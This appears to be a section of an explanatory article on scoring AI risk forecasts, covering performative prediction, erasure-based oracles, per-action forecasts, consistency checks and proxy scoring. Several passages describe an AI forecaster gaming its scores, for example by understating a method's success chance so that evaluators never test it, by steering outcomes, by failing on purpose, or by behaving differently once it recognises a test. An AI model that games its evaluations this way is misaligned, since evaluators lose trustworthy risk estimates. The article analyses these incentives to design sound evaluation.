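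For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the evaluator likes, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With an influence of 0.5 and a maximum error of 0.7 points, one such rule makes accuracy about 360 times as important near 67% as near 50%. Any rule that keeps errors this small provably has a similar imbalance. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

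No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, such as no harm, minor harm and major harm. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, left an average distance of 0.10 between the stated and true probabilities.

Honest forecasts can still do harm. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate if published. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, so the AI gains nothing by choosing the one that makes a run less likely. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training methods that treat the event's probability as given while they adjust the forecast. Under suitable conditions these methods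 lead to an honest forecast, but which one depends on accidents such as the starting point.

### Scoring the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) removes the incentive to influence events by rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Each answer has a small chance of being erased before anyone reads it, in which case an automated system later scores it against the outcome. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. The oracle therefore does best by stating how likely the event would be if nobody read the forecast. In the safeguards example, this is the 30% that staff need to know.

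They tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicted 6, publishing the forecast raised its profit to 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

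For safety forecasts, the main drawback is that nobody can act on an erased warning. If 2% of forecasts are erased, 1,000 forecasts provide only 20 scored outcomes. If each has a 30% risk of an incident, about six of those 20 would be incidents that staff had no warning of. That may be acceptable in a sealed test environment, but not when an incident could be a catastrophe. Evaluators also can't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle's forecast might take the second's influence into account. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the system's internal planning, so nobody has to ignore a real warning. But then no real outcome tests the prediction of what would happen without a warning.

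### Forecasts for each possible action

A simpler approach is to ask for the risk under each action, such as 30% without safeguards and 3% with them. Both numbers can be right whatever staff decide. Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action. If a high number also makes staff more careful in other ways, the forecast must also specify those precautions.

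Evaluators can score only the forecast for the action they take, and a forecaster can exploit this. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that can be applied to two methods of searching a system for flaws. The first has a 50% chance of finding one and the second has a 25% chance. The evaluator uses whichever method has the higher stated chance. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster says the first method has only a 20% chance, the evaluator uses the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19. The evaluator never tries the first method, so they cannot discover the lie.

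Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general. The incentive is better when every risk is below 50% and the evaluator always chooses the lowest-risk action, because the safest action is then also the most predictable.

Evaluators can remove the incentive by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every action, and then dividing each penalty by the probability of the action they took. If they use the less favoured search method 5% of the time, its penalties count 20 times as much. Each method then contributes the same amount to the expected score however often they use it, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering them. But a few heavily weighted outcomes can dominate the score, and evaluators must sometimes take an action they believe is worse, which for a forecast about safeguards means sometimes leaving them off.

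*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes forecasters compete by scoring each one relative to a rival. Making the event more predictable then helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. This works best if the rival is well informed. Otherwise, a forecaster may gain by steering decisions towards the actions its rival understands least.

If evaluators can repeat a task, they can subtract the unpredictability from the score. Suppose a model makes n attempts and succeeds in a share s of them. For a stated probability p, Boeken and colleagues' estimate of the forecast's error is

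(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals the squared difference between the stated probability and the true one. A model that honestly states 80% and tries its best has an expected penalty of zero, and so does one that states 0% and fails every time. Deliberate failure no longer improves the score, but the score still doesn't reward trying. The method also rewards information about individual tasks. In the example with 200 easy tasks and 800 hard ones, the base-rate forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09 and the ideal forecaster's is zero.

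Safeguards in real use can hide whether a model has a hazardous capability. Evaluators can have a separate team test the model in a sealed environment without the usual safeguards, then score the forecast against the results. This requires many attempts by people who are good at getting the model to perform, and the results may not apply outside the test. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

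### When nobody sees the outcome

Some errors are detectable without seeing any outcomes, because they are logical inconsistencies. If a forecaster gives a claim a 70% chance and its denial a 60% chance, at least one number must be wrong. Changing them to 55% and 45% lowers the combined Brier penalty by 0.045 whether or not the claim is true. In general, if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 100% by g, moving each by g/2 to correct the sum lowers the combined penalty by g²/2.

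In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used such checks to show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to ten checks. One requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. The paper measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for a claim and its denial give a guaranteed profit of about 0.01. The profit is nearly six times as large for probabilities of 89% and 1%, although their sum is also ten points away from 100%. The measure is therefore well suited to rare dangers, where small differences in probability matter most.

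Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models, using questions whose answers were known. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores, and for some consistency checks the correlation was above 0.9. Other checks were poor indicators of accuracy.

Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy some consistency checks, the forecaster did better on those checks but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Training a model to pass consistency checks could therefore make the checks less useful as evidence of its accuracy.

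*Beyond Calibration*, a September 2026 paper by Li, He and Li, tests whether models' probabilities obey the axioms of probability. It shares its main title with the study of confidence before and after answering. The test covers 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. The table compares Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen, the study used both the probability the model stated and the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer. The last column and last row are calculated from the rules above.

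| | Jev | Qwen, stated | Qwen, first word | 50% on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sum for a label and its denial and 100% | 6.4 points | 12.2 points | 29.3 points | 0 |
| Pairs with a gap above 10 points | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% | 0% |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% | 6.7% | 11.9% | 41.7% | 0% |
| Brier penalty that correction would save, per pair | at least 0.002 | at least 0.007 | at least 0.043 | 0 |

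Jev's gaps were about five times as large as random variation between repeated answers would explain. An evaluator who relied on this check would still rank a forecaster who knows nothing above all three real ones.

Adding more checks helps only up to a point. A forecaster who states 50% for everything passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks. That forecaster fails the check on P and Q, for example, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. The same forecaster also fails the check in *Beyond Calibration* that adds up the probabilities of the three labels, with a total of 150%, compared with an average of 114% for Jev. But a forecaster who gives each label a 33.3% chance and each denial a 66.7% chance passes every check in that study.

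A forecaster who treats every basic claim as an independent coin flip, and calculates the combinations correctly, passes all ten of Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks. So does one who invents a detailed story about the future and gives 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. The first forecaster is as unsharp as possible on the basic claims and the second is as sharp as possible, but neither knows anything about what will happen. Consistency checks can prove that forecasts are wrong, but not that consistent forecasts contain information.

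Forecasts can also be scored against other people's judgment instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters predict what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and are scored on how close they come. This encourages honesty if each forecaster expects the other group to get close to the truth. But if both groups expect everyone to say 10%, they can all get perfect scores by saying 10%, whatever the real risk is. Someone with good evidence that the risk is 3% would score worse by saying so. This method is especially unreliable when the forecasters are copies of one language model, because they are likely to share the same mistakes.

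Evaluators can also score forecasts on a proxy, such as near misses in place of catastrophes, or an expert panel's ruling on whether a model has crossed a disputed threshold. A proxy has a real outcome, so evaluators can use a proper score, but that score rewards predictions of the proxy. Suppose a panel declares the threshold crossed in 70% of the cases where it has been, and in 10% of the cases where it hasn't. A forecaster who is 90% sure that a model has crossed it gets the best expected score by stating

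0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%.

If evaluators knew the panel's error rates, they could convert the 64% back to 90%, but to measure those rates they would need some cases where the truth eventually became clear. They would also need to know how often near misses turn into catastrophes, and there are no past cases to learn this from if that kind of catastrophe has never happened.
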